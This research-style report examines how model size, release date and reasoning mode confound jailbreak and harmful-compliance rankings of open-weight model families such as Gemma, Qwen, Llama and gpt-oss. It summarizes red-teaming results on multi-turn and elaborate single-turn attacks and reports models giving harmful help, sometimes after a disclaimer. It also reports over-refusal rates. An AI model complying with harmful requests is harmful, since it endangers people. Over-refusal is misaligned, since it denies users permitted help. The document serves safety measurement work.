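# Model size, release date and reasoning mode as confounders in safety comparisons of open-weight model families

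## What is being compared when one model family is called safer than another?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through an app or a paid interface. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* reports that in 2025 open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (general-purpose models that other products are built on). The networking company Cisco counted about 400 million downloads of the leading open-weight models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by August 2025.

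Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters and monitoring that a developer may add to a hosted service. Safety therefore depends more on the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which researchers regularly test. They often report results by model family, meaning the models of all sizes and generations that one developer releases under one name. The families that appear repeatedly in these tests are Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google), gpt-oss (OpenAI), and Mistral and DeepSeek, which are named after their developers. Readers tend to take a ranking of families as evidence about the companies, and infer that the developer of a family near the safe end put more work into safety.

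Attributing a safety difference to the developers requires isolating the developer effect, which is the difference that remains between their models when size, release date and reasoning mode are equal. Published rankings rarely isolate it because the ranked models usually differ in all three.

Size means parameter count. Alibaba (2025) released Qwen3 as eight models, ranging from 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B) to 235B. Six are dense models, which use every parameter to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so describing their size requires both the total and the active parameter count. The largest Qwen3 model has 235B parameters in total and 22B active per token. The smaller gpt-oss model has 21B in total and 3.6B active, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*.

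A model first learns to predict text in a long phase called pretraining. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and shapes most of how it responds to users. Two developers could start from similar pretrained models and end with very different refusal behavior, which is why people read safety scores as a sign of a developer's effort.

Reasoning mode is a newer source of difference. A reasoning variant is a model, or a mode of one, that writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this technique has brought especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Some developers offer it as a separate model and others as a mode that users can turn on. DeepSeek describes its V3.1 as one model with two modes, "Think" and "Non-Think", which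 may answer the same harmful request differently even though they share a name.

### How a safety test arrives at a number

The simplest test gives a model a list of plainly worded harmful requests and measures the share it helps with, called the harmful-compliance rate. When testers word or stage the requests to get past refusals, this share is called the attack success rate (ASR). The attacker gets one message in a single-turn test but can send more in a multi-turn test, adapting them to the model's replies.

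Neither rate is enough by itself, because a model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. Careful testers also report the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

The boundary between harmful and harmless requests is less firm than these definitions suggest. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published set of 160 "harmful" requests with which models had complied between 31% and 52% of the time without any attack. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and others asked how adult websites charge their subscribers. Of the ten requests filed under political activities, the researchers judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. The test counts answers to the acceptable requests against a model, even though those answers are useful.

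Then somebody has to decide which answers count as harmful help. With thousands of answers the job usually goes to another language model, called the judge, and judges make mistakes. For a test with one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate at which the model gives harmful help, TPR is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. In their example two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%. Error rates that produce this are a TPR of 76% with an FPR of 16% for the first model, and 90% with 30% for the second. So a gap of 14 points can appear between two equally safe models when the judge handles their styles of answer differently.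 Something like this has happened in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose judges often mistook one safe behavior of Claude 2.1, a closed model from Anthropic, for harmful help, and rarely made that mistake with other models.

The number of attempts matters too. Some studies count a request as a success if any one of many tries succeeds. A request that works 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. One published comparison used 392 tries and set its figure beside a rival method's one-try figure.

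Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two ASRs can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each measures its quantity accurately. Their argument concerns attack methods as much as models, but a ranking of model families has to meet the same conditions before we consider size or release date.

### Cisco's test of eight models

In November 2025, Cisco's AI security group published a much-cited ranking of this kind in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). The group tested one open-weight model from each of eight developers. In the single-turn phase, each model received 1,024 prompts drawn at random from Cisco's private database. In the multi-turn phase, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, played the attacker and scored the results. It pursued 96 harmful aims with five conversational strategies, over an average of five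 to ten turns.

The table lists the two ASRs the team published for each model, along with the model's size and the release date of its weights, sorted from highest to lowest multi-turn ASR.

| Model (developer) | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights released | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 123B | 123B | July 24, 2024 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
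| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 70B | 70B | December 6, 2024 | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 32B | 32B | April 29, 2025 | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 671B | 37B | August 20, 2025 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 14B | 14B | January 8, 2025 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 106B | 12B | July 28, 2025 | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 21B | 3.6B | August 5, 2025 | 6.35% | 39.66% |
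| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 1B | 1B | March 12, 2025 | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The sizes and dates come from outside Cisco's paper. Most are from the developers: the license text in Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024), the launch post by Sanseviero and Schmid (2025), *Introducing Gemma 3*, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the model pages for DeepSeek V3.1 and *GLM-4.5-Air*. DeepSeek's date comes from NVIDIA (2025), which also hosts the model. Two other release dates come from posts the programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time, Willison (2024), *Mistral Large 2*, and Willison (2025), *GLM-4.5*. Microsoft presented Phi-4 in December 2024 but at first offered it only through its own cloud service. The weights reached Hugging Face on January 8, 2025, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources its Phi-4 small language model* (2025). Phi-4 is the third oldest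 of the eight models on either date.

The eight models averaged a single-turn rate of 13.11% and a multi-turn rate of 64.21%. Chang and colleagues give most weight to the difference between a model's two rates, which they call the security gap. The gap is largest for Qwen3-32B (73 percentage points), Mistral Large 2 (71) and Llama 3.3 70B (70), and smallest for Gemma 3 1B (about 11).

They infer the developers' priorities from these gaps. On their account, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral ship capable models and leave safety to whoever deploys them, while Google and OpenAI have a stronger safety posture. They cite the companies' own documents as support. Meta tells developers that they are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", and Mistral's page for Large 2 states that the model "does not have any moderation mechanisms". They also note that the technical reports from Alibaba,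 DeepSeek and Mistral do not discuss safety or security. Their wording is cautious in places (alignment strategy "may factor into" resilience), but in the conclusion they write that the results "reflected which labs invested in multi-turn alignment", with Gemma 3 1B as the example.

The documents are evidence about priorities, but the gap between the single-turn and multi-turn rates is weaker evidence. The two rates come from different sets of requests, and a conversation of five to ten turns gives an attacker more chances than a single message does. A model can also have a small gap because it did badly on the single-turn test, which is part of what happened with Gemma. The ranking also changes if the rates are divided instead of subtracted. Phi-4 then has the steepest rise, at about 8.5 times, and Mistral Large 2 has the second smallest, at 4.2 times. The paper doesn't explain why subtraction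 should track a developer's intentions better than division.

Chance also plays some part. With 1,024 prompts, a single-turn rate in this range has a margin of error of about two points either way. For the multi-turn phase, Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models". If that is the total, each model had about 62, and a rate near 50% could be off by 12 points either way. The order of the models in the middle of the table is therefore uncertain. The top and bottom positions look more reliable, since Mistral Large 2 had the highest rate and Gemma 3 1B the lowest under all five strategies. The paper gives no over-refusal rates, so readers cannot tell whether the low-scoring models also refused harmless requests.

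### Size and date as confounders

In comparisons of model families, a confounder is a factor that influences both which models represent a family and how they score, and so distorts the comparison. Age is a confounder in the same way when one swimming club sends its ten-year-olds to a race and another sends its adults. If the adults win, that doesn't show that their club has better coaches, because age determined both who swam for each club and how fast they swam.

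The eight models Cisco compared differ widely in size and release date. Google's has 1B parameters and Mistral's has 123B. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3* lists versions with 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters, and Cisco picked the smallest. OpenAI's model is also the smaller of its pair. The releases span almost 13 months, from July 2024 to August 2025, which is a long time because developers revise their post-training with every generation.

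Reasoning mode also varies. Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.5-Air can each run with or without written reasoning, and the gpt-oss models are reasoning models with adjustable effort. Chang and colleagues do not report which mode or effort level they used for any of them.

A rank correlation gives a rough idea of how closely the safety order follows size or date. One ranks the eight models by multi-turn ASR, ranks them again by, say, total parameters, and compares each model's two positions. With d for the difference between the positions and n for the number of models, the coefficient is

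ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, equals +1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The values below were calculated for this report from the table above and were not published by Cisco. For total parameters, the squared rank differences add up to 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/504, or about +0.62, meaning attacks tended to succeed more often against the larger models. For release date, they add up to 128 and ρ is about −0.52, meaning attacks tended to succeed less often against the newer models.

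Eight models are not enough to establish either trend. With so few, a correlation coefficient must be above roughly 0.74 or below roughly −0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and neither coefficient is.

Active parameters give a much closer match. DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-32B swap adjacent places, and every other model holds the same position in both orders, so the squared differences sum to 2 and ρ is about +0.98. Only eight of the 40,320 possible orderings of eight models match this well or better, so chance is a poor explanation. Caution is still warranted because nobody chose active parameters as the measure before seeing the results, and the total count, an equally natural choice, gives a much weaker match.

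Even a better correlation could not separate the effect of model size from that of the developer, because Cisco tested only one model per developer. The four models with at least 32B active parameters all have multi-turn rates of 79% or more, and the four with 14B or fewer are all below 55%. But the four larger models come from Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the companies whose documents Chang and colleagues fault for saying little about safety or leaving it to others. Size and company priorities therefore divide the eight models into the same two groups. No statistical method can tell the two explanations apart from these data alone, and both may be partly right. Separating them would require testing several sizes from the same developer, or models of similar size from different developers.

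Chang and colleagues suggest further research on model size. They ask whether larger models in a family would resist attacks better because they understand context more fully, or worse because their added capacity gives an attacker more to exploit. A 1B model may also sometimes fail to give harmful help because it produces little useful output of any kind. A test that counts only attacks that achieve their aim would record that failure as safety.

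If Gemma's multi-turn result reflects Google's investment in safety, its single-turn result should reflect it too, but Gemma is in the weaker half on single-turn attacks. Its score of 15.33% is a little worse than the average of 13.11% and more than double the 6.35% of Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b. In one category of attack, Gemma's rate was 33.7%, close to the 35.8% of Mistral Large 2 and far from the 5.1% of gpt-oss-20b.

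The choice of test also affects how models rank outside the small and open-weight groups. When Cisco later ran single-turn and multi-turn tests on 15 closed models from five American companies, single-turn rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% and multi-turn rates from 7.9% to 88.3%. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the two tests ranked the models differently, so a claim that one family is safer than another is incomplete unless it names the test.

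### What a family name covers

The label on a row can mislead, because "Qwen3" covers models whose sizes differ by a factor of almost 400. A claim that "Qwen" scored 86% describes only one 32B model on one test. A second study could test the 4B version in the other reasoning mode and publish a quite different figure under the same name.

DeepSeek is the most troublesome case. Its main models have 671B total parameters and are expensive to run, so many research groups test smaller models that carry the DeepSeek name. In January 2025, DeepSeek released six such models, with between 1.5B and 70B parameters, alongside its reasoning model R1. It made them by distillation, taking four Qwen models pretrained by Alibaba and two Llama models pretrained by Meta and training them further on text that R1 had written. A harmful-compliance rate for one of them therefore reflects Alibaba's or Meta's work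 as well as DeepSeek's, and the further training can itself change how often a model refuses. A study that groups these models under "DeepSeek" and compares them with "Qwen" and "Llama" is partly comparing Qwen and Llama models with modified versions of themselves.

A model's family name can also obscure who trained it. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware and models, Meta's license for Llama 3.3 requires anyone who distributes a model derived from it to begin the new model's name with "Llama". A model with that name may therefore refuse requests, or fail to refuse them, because of training by a company other than Meta. Google counted more than 60,000 community-made variants of Gemma by March 2025, and their makers may have strengthened the original safety training, weakened it or left it alone. A researcher who downloads a model by its family name has to check who trained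 it last before attributing its safety score to anyone.

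## Do larger models comply with harmful requests more or less often?

Cisco tested only one model from each company, so its results could not isolate the effect of size. Other researchers have held the developer fixed by testing different sizes of Gemma, Qwen, gpt-oss and several smaller families. Larger models complied more often in some of these tests and less often in others, depending mostly on how the test worded its requests and what the judge counted as harmful.

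### Why size can push the rate up or down

A model can refuse a harmful request only if it recognizes what the request is for. Larger models learn more from their training data, so they are better able to connect a question with the harm an answer could cause. They should also be better at telling dangerous questions from innocent ones that use similar words. If recognition were all that mattered, larger models would have lower rates of both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

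Larger models may also benefit more from the same amount of safety training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained models of many sizes on attacks that had succeeded against them, a method called adversarial training. The larger models needed fewer examples to become equally resistant, although their training took more computing power overall.

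Some tests surround the harmful request with long or complicated instructions, or spread it over several messages. These succeed only if the model can follow them, and larger models are better at this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) includes scores on IFEval, which tests whether models obey precise instructions. Llama 3.1 scored 73.4 at 8B, 80.2 at 70B and 84.8 at 405B, and Qwen2.5 scored 73.0 at 7B, 78.9 at 32B and 83.0 at 72B. A larger model also knows more, so when it does comply, its answer is more likely to contain something usable.

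Very small models may lose track of a long prompt and write something irrelevant, which most scoring rules count as safe. The next larger model may follow the prompt and give a harmful answer.

### What the early scaling studies found

In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues had people try to get harmful answers from models of three sizes. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained on human feedback, but not if they had been given other kinds of safety training, according to Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues in *Code Red!* (2025).

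A year later, in *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in base models, which have had pretraining but little or no post-training. They used elaborate single-turn prompts on families such as Llama 2 (7B to 70B) and Falcon (7B and 40B). Average ASR rose with size in every family they tested at more than one size. That average covers eight kinds of bad behavior, including leaking personal data and agreeing with false sums, so it measures much more than compliance with harmful requests.

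Mo and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. The chat versions of Llama 2 and MPT, whose developers had included safety training, had a lower attack success rate than their base models. The post-trained versions of Falcon and Mistral, tuned mainly to follow instructions, had a higher attack success rate than their base models.

In a paper first circulated in 2024, Howe and colleagues tried to measure the trend more carefully. They used Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a research family of ten models from 14M to 12B parameters that share the same pretraining data. Most of their tasks were simple classification problems, such as spotting spam, on models without safety training. On these tasks, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On movie reviews, an automated attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the 12B model less than 20% of the time,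 but on spam, a 6.7B model was easier to fool than one with 124M parameters.

The result was different when Howe and colleagues gave harmful requests to the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 14B. Each larger model was more resistant to the attack. The researchers scored only the requests that a model had refused before the attack. Otherwise, a model that never refuses anything would look the same as one that the attack had broken.

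Together, these studies suggested that larger models are safer when the developer has done some safety training, and that without it, greater size improves safety unreliably or reduces it. Work published in 2026 weakens that conclusion because it includes model families with safety training whose larger models are less safe than their smaller ones.

### Several sizes from one developer

For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated 1,768 new harmful prompts so that models could not have seen them in training. They drew 830 from a database of documented AI incidents and made the other 938 by rewording. They judged the responses with gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, an openly available safety classifier, and measured over-refusal with 684 harmless prompts on sensitive topics. The table shows the families with clear size steps.

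| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.9% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.4% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9% | 16.1% |

On the same test with the same judge, larger models give unsafe answers more often in Google's Gemma 3 family but less often in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Gemma 3's unsafe rate more than doubles between 1B and 27B. The small drop from 12B to 27B could be due to chance, but the rise from 1B to 12B is far too large for that. The larger gpt-oss model also refuses fewer harmless prompts, as would be expected if it recognized intent better. Qwen3.5's unsafe rate also tends to fall with size, but it is too close to zero to show much of a trend.

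Deniz and colleagues inspected Gemma's answers to a separate set of harmful prompts and describe a pattern of "disclaimer-then-compliance", in which the 27B model opens with an ethical warning and then provides the harmful content in full. For comparison, they print two answers from the 1B model, one an outright refusal and the other general advice without the harmful detail. The refusal looks like real caution, but the general advice could equally reflect a lack of knowledge, and the paper doesn't report how often each kind of answer occurred.

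The size effect also depends on how hard the test is. On an older set of public tests, Gemma 3 1B scored 93.3% and the 27B version 92.2%, a difference of 1.1 points, compared with 8.3 points on the new prompts. The effect is less regular in Llama 3. The 70B model answered unsafely 48.3% of the time and the 8B model about 15% less often, but the 1B and 3B models did not continue the trend.

The paper's exact figures are not fully reliable, because its main results disagree with an appendix that compares two judges. Under the same judge, Gemma 3 27B is 85.5% safe in the main results and 13.5% safe in the appendix. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures are 51.7% and 26.3%. The appendix leaves out the smaller Gemma 3 models, so it neither confirms nor refutes the trend. The Gemma 3 models also seem to have answered a different selection of prompts from the rest, since their percentages for cyber threats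 fit a total of 118 prompts, while those of the other models fit 151. The safety ranking of the Gemma 3 sizes is therefore more reliable than any comparison between Gemma 3 and another family.

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 small models from 15 families, with between 135M and 5B parameters, and added a 12B and a 14B model for comparison. They put each of 70 harmful questions to every model directly, through ten kinds of single-turn attack and through one multi-turn attack. They scored the responses with a classifier from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark.

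Across the 59 models, size had almost no correlation with average ASR (ρ = +0.11, not statistically significant), because opposing trends cancel out in the average. On two single-turn tests with long, elaborate prompts, larger models did significantly worse (ρ = +0.50 and +0.44). Four sizes of Qwen3 illustrate this within one generation of a single family.

| Qwen3 size | Direct request | Elaborate single-turn test A | Elaborate single-turn test B | Multi-turn test | Average of all 12 |
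|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 35.7% | 41.4% | 48.6% | 30.0% | 45.2% |
| 1.7B | 24.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 38.6% | 50.4% |
| 4B | 22.9% | 70.0% | 48.6% | 38.6% | 40.5% |
| 14B | 20.0% | 95.7% | 10.0% | 45.7% | 40.6% |

As Qwen3 models get larger, compliance with direct requests falls at every step, while the attack success rate (ASR) on test A more than doubles and the multi-turn ASR rises by half. Test B is an exception, since the 14B model gives harmful help only 10% of the time. Alibaba may have trained the larger model to refuse prompts of that particular style, but the study doesn't provide enough evidence to tell. With 70 questions, each one changes the score by 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between neighboring rows mean little. Wang and colleagues also cut responses off at 512 tokens, which could stop a model that reasons at length before it reaches its answer.

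StableLM, a family from Stability AI, shows the same reversal. On direct requests, its 1.6B chat model gave harmful help 75.7% of the time and its 12B model 18.6%. On test B, the rates were 65.7% and 85.7%, respectively.

The researchers also compared each small model's ASR with its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Models with higher scores tended to comply less often with direct requests (ρ = −0.71) but more often on the multi-turn test (+0.54) and test A (+0.55). Safety is thus more clearly related to capability than to parameter count, which makes sense if size matters mainly by making models more capable.

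Some of the low scores come from models that could not follow the more complex attacks. MobiLlama 0.5B gave harmful help on 52.9% of direct requests but only 1.4% of multi-turn attacks, a pattern that safety training probably doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues used another model to rate each answer's relevance to the question, and found that the families with the greatest apparent resistance to complex attacks gave the least relevant answers. In Gemma 3, this apparent resistance disappeared between the 270M version, which had an ASR of 0% on both elaborate tests, and the 1B version, which had 92.9% on test A and 87.1% on test B.

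Gemma 3 1B had the lowest multi-turn ASR of the eight models in Cisco's ranking, at 25.86%. In the multi-turn test by Wang and colleagues, it reached 44.3%, slightly above Qwen3 4B's 38.6%. So the 1B model can understand elaborate attacks and comply with them. Its low ASR in Cisco's test may be partly due to the attacker or judge Cisco used.

Training often affects compliance with harmful requests more than size does. One version of MiniCPM 2B was trained on example answers, and another of the same size had that training and then learned to prefer some answers over others. The first gave harmful help on 18.6% of direct requests and the second on 45.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and covered safety too little.

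The results for distilled models are similar. The 1.5B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 had an average ASR of 28.9% over the 12 tests. Two other 1.5B models, whose distillation data included examples of reasoning about safety, averaged 6.7% and 1.6%. No size difference within the study was associated with as consistent a change. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons are observational, because models in one family can also differ in ways that their developers never disclosed.

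### Size trends across developers

Comparisons that pool many developers more often conclude that larger models are safer. Phare, a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, covers more than 50 open and closed models from ten developers. Giskard's *In-depth Analysis* reports that larger models are generally safer, except on encoding-based tests, where a model has to decode the request before it can respond and larger models are better at decoding. Giskard publishes no figure for the size trend. It also counts factual accuracy and resistance to misinformation as safety. Both depend on knowledge, so part of the larger models' advantage is unrelated to refusing harmful requests.

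Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested a narrower domain, giving 70 models 509 harmful programming requests on topics such as malware and copyright infringement. They sorted the answers into four types: refusals, harmless information, harmful help with a warning, and harmful help without one. Among the models whose size was public, from 3B to 504B parameters, larger ones gave harmful help without a warning less often (a correlation of −0.27) and refused more often (+0.21). They also gave harmful help with a warning slightly less often (−0.11), so they were not just adding warnings to the same help.

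A correlation of −0.27 is weak. Size accounts for about 7% of the variation between models, and a correlation this weak is significant at the usual 5% level only with at least 54 models. The sample also includes community-made models whose makers deliberately removed refusals from the training data. If those models tend to be small, they would produce a size trend by themselves.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues offer another explanation for their own result. Only organizations with a lot of money can train very large models, and they can also afford more safety work. Large models would then be safer on average even if adding parameters did nothing for safety. A study of size can therefore mistake the effect of the company for the effect of size, and a ranking of companies can make the reverse mistake.

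In comparisons of many models, model family often matters a good deal. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested 72 models, reports that family was a strong determinant of how often they carried out harmful instructions. A Huawei study of 32 models found no consistent trend with size.

### How the scoring rule changes the trend

Two studies tested the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5B parameters, on direct harmful requests. Howe and colleagues had a judge check whether the model answered the question, and found that the 0.5B model refused 55.6% of the time and the 14B model 98.1%. Wang and colleagues checked whether the answer contained harmful content, and found it in 12.9% of the 0.5B model's answers and 14.3% of the 3B model's. The question sets differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but size had a large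 effect only in the first study. This is probably because the smallest model often tries to answer without producing anything harmful.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues deliberately measured willingness, so they scored models that wrote malware the same whether or not it worked. This is a sensible way to study what a developer trained a model to do, and it keeps weak models from looking safe just because they are incompetent. It also makes larger models look safer than they would if only usable help counted as compliance.

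The HarmBench classifier falls somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues found that it marked some answers from a small TinyLlama model as harmful when the model had only repeated a generic phrase. Dolly, another model family of that generation, repeated itself in most of its supposedly harmful answers. A judge that required specific, workable detail would further lower the harmful-response rates of such models, and the danger would seem to grow faster with size.

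How the judge treats warnings can also skew the result. If it counted an opening disclaimer as a sign of safety, the 27B Gemma model's safety score would rise much more than that of the 1B model, which more often refuses outright.

Large models therefore compare best with small ones when the test makes direct requests and the judge looks for refusals, and worst when the test is elaborate or multi-turn and the judge looks for usable harm. Cisco's multi-turn test is close to the second kind, so size alone could roughly account for the larger models' tendency to score worse on it, whatever each company spent on safety.

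### Total or active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model has a total parameter count, which limits how much it can store from its training data, and an active parameter count, which determines how much computation goes into each token. Ranking models by total count can give a different order than ranking them by active count.

Shanghai AI Lab's overview of its test models lists DeepSeek-V3-0324 at 685B parameters, which includes the 671B main model and 14B of auxiliary weights. This ties it with DeepSeek-R1-0528 as the largest open-weight model in the list, above Llama 3.1 at 405B and 70B. But only 37B of DeepSeek-V3-0324's parameters are active for each token, about half as many as in the 70B Llama. A researcher looking for a model of similar size to compare it with could choose the 405B Llama based on total parameters, or a 32B Qwen based on active parameters.

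Benchmark scores do not show whether total or active parameter count is the better measure of DeepSeek-V3-0324's size. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge exam, it scored 83.3, against 73.8 for the 405B Llama and 68.0 for the 70B one. On IFEval it scored 81.9, between the two Llama models. If recognizing harm depends mostly on knowledge, the total count may be the better measure, but nobody has shown that it does.

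SSP-Bench includes one pair of models that helps separate the effect of active parameters from that of total parameters. Google released Gemma 4 as a dense 31B model and as a mixture-of-experts model with 26B total and 4B active parameters. Their unsafe rates were 20.0% and 18.6%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two models have similar total parameter counts but differ almost eightfold in active parameters, so this pair doesn't support the idea that active parameters drive the unsafe rate. That is a reason to be cautious about Cisco's data, where ranking the models by active parameters gave almost the same order as ranking them by multi-turn ASR. A single pair on a different type of test can't rule the idea out, and the Qwen3.5 models, which also come in both designs, all have unsafe rates too close to zero for a useful comparison.

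Newer models can follow instructions better than older, larger ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 88.5 on IFEval, above the 84.8 of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released less than five months earlier. Qwen3 8B scored 87.2, above the 83.0 of Qwen2.5 72B. If following instructions well makes a model vulnerable to elaborate tests, an 8B model from 2025 should be grouped with the largest models of 2024, and matching models by size alone will miss this.

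## Are newer models safer, and why would release date matter?

In the broadest comparisons, newer models are somewhat safer on average, but the trend is weak, and several families became less safe from one generation to the next. Release date matters only as a proxy for whatever changed between two releases, which includes more than the developer's own safety work.

### How safety training changed

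Developers first taught refusal by example. Supervised training uses requests paired with written answers and makes the model more likely to give those answers. In safety training, the requests are harmful and the answers are refusals. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), for example, mixed refusals from an existing set of unsafe requests into general-purpose instruction data. Meta's chat versions of Llama 2 had this kind of safety training by 2023. Other developers did less. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how well models resist attacks, lists the safety methods disclosed for ten models. For Mistral 7B v0.2, also from 2023, it lists only a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message.

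A model trained on examples that begin with a refusal mostly learns to refuse in its opening words. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) added part of a harmful answer, of random length, before the refusal in training examples. The model then also learned to stop partway through an answer.

Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one better than the other. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), dates from 2023 and minimizes

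loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)) ] )

Here, x is the request, a is the preferred answer and b is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model currently gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as a becomes more likely and b less likely. Training on this loss makes a model safer only if the pairs favor safe answers, and the pairs used for MiniCPM 2B apparently did not.

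Xu and colleagues list supervised training and DPO for Llama 3 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-V3, they list reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for better answers. All three models were released in 2024.

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks that have worked against it. Research groups had published versions for language models by 2024, but it is hard to say when open-weight developers adopted it, because many disclose little. Xu and colleagues do not list it for any of the five open-weight models they cover, and their entry for Qwen3-235B, from 2025, is "Not disclosed".

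The most recent step is to train a reasoning model to consider a written safety policy before it answers. OpenAI calls this deliberative alignment, and the survey lists it for o1-mini, a closed model from 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025, is the most likely early example among open-weight models, because it comes from the same company and also reasons before answering. Other groups have applied the idea to small models, including the two distilled 1.5B models whose training data contained reasoning about safety.

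These dates are approximate, and developers often combine the methods. Training has also begun to reward different behavior. Refusal training depends on the apparent intent of a request, while the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) judges the answer. It rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy, and rewards a clear refusal only when no such answer exists. On a borderline request, a model trained this way may give general, harmless help where an older model would refuse. A judge that looks only for refusals would then score the newer model as less safe.

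### What else changes with time

Pretraining data can change between releases whether or not a developer works on safety. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the web has accumulated text written by chatbots, including refusals. A model pretrained on recent web pages could therefore learn to refuse before any safety training.

The 2024 post *Base LLMs refuse too* tested three base models on 100 harmful requests. They refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Two of them, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, are newer than ChatGPT, and many of their refusals resemble a chat model's. LLaMA 1 7B was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half the requests, though often in short, blunt sentences, some of which claimed that it did not understand or could not help. So a base model can learn to refuse without any chatbot text.

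Word counts also give the idea little support. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compares how often different kinds of training data contain phrases in which an assistant speaks about itself. One such phrase occurs 2,664 times per billion tokens in a collection of instruction data, 0.28 times per billion in Dolma, a public pretraining collection from 2023, and never in the Pile, a pretraining collection from 2020. Neither pretraining collection covers 2024 or later, however, and a phrase can be rare even if refusals in other words are common.

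Developers can also add refusals to pretraining data deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned web pages classified as significantly harmful into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. Commenters on the 2024 post pointed out that Alibaba had used earlier Qwen models to write some of Qwen2's pretraining data and had also included instruction data. A base model's refusals can thus reflect its developer's choices. The idea that newer models are safer because chatbot text leaked into their pretraining data remains a hypothesis.

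Published methods may also spread between developers. For example, academic researchers published DPO in 2023, and Meta used it for Llama 3 a year later. We don't know how much of the improvement in safety comes from such borrowing. If borrowing matters, developers of all kinds should improve over the same period. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* found that newer models carried out harmful instructions at lower rates, both among 26 closed models (ρ = −0.40) and among 46 open-weight ones (ρ = −0.46). But the same pattern would appear if each company had improved independently, so the role of borrowing is also a hypothesis. Larger open-weight models in that study also had lower rates (ρ = −0.36), and separating the effect of size from that of date takes a regression that includes both.

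Newer models may also have seen the test questions. Safety researchers publish their questions, other websites copy them, and the copies can end up in the training data of later models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites evidence that this has become more common, but for benchmarks in general, not safety tests specifically. Exposure doesn't always make a model look safer, because a list of harmful questions copied without answers would not teach it to refuse them.

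### A survey's gap between generations

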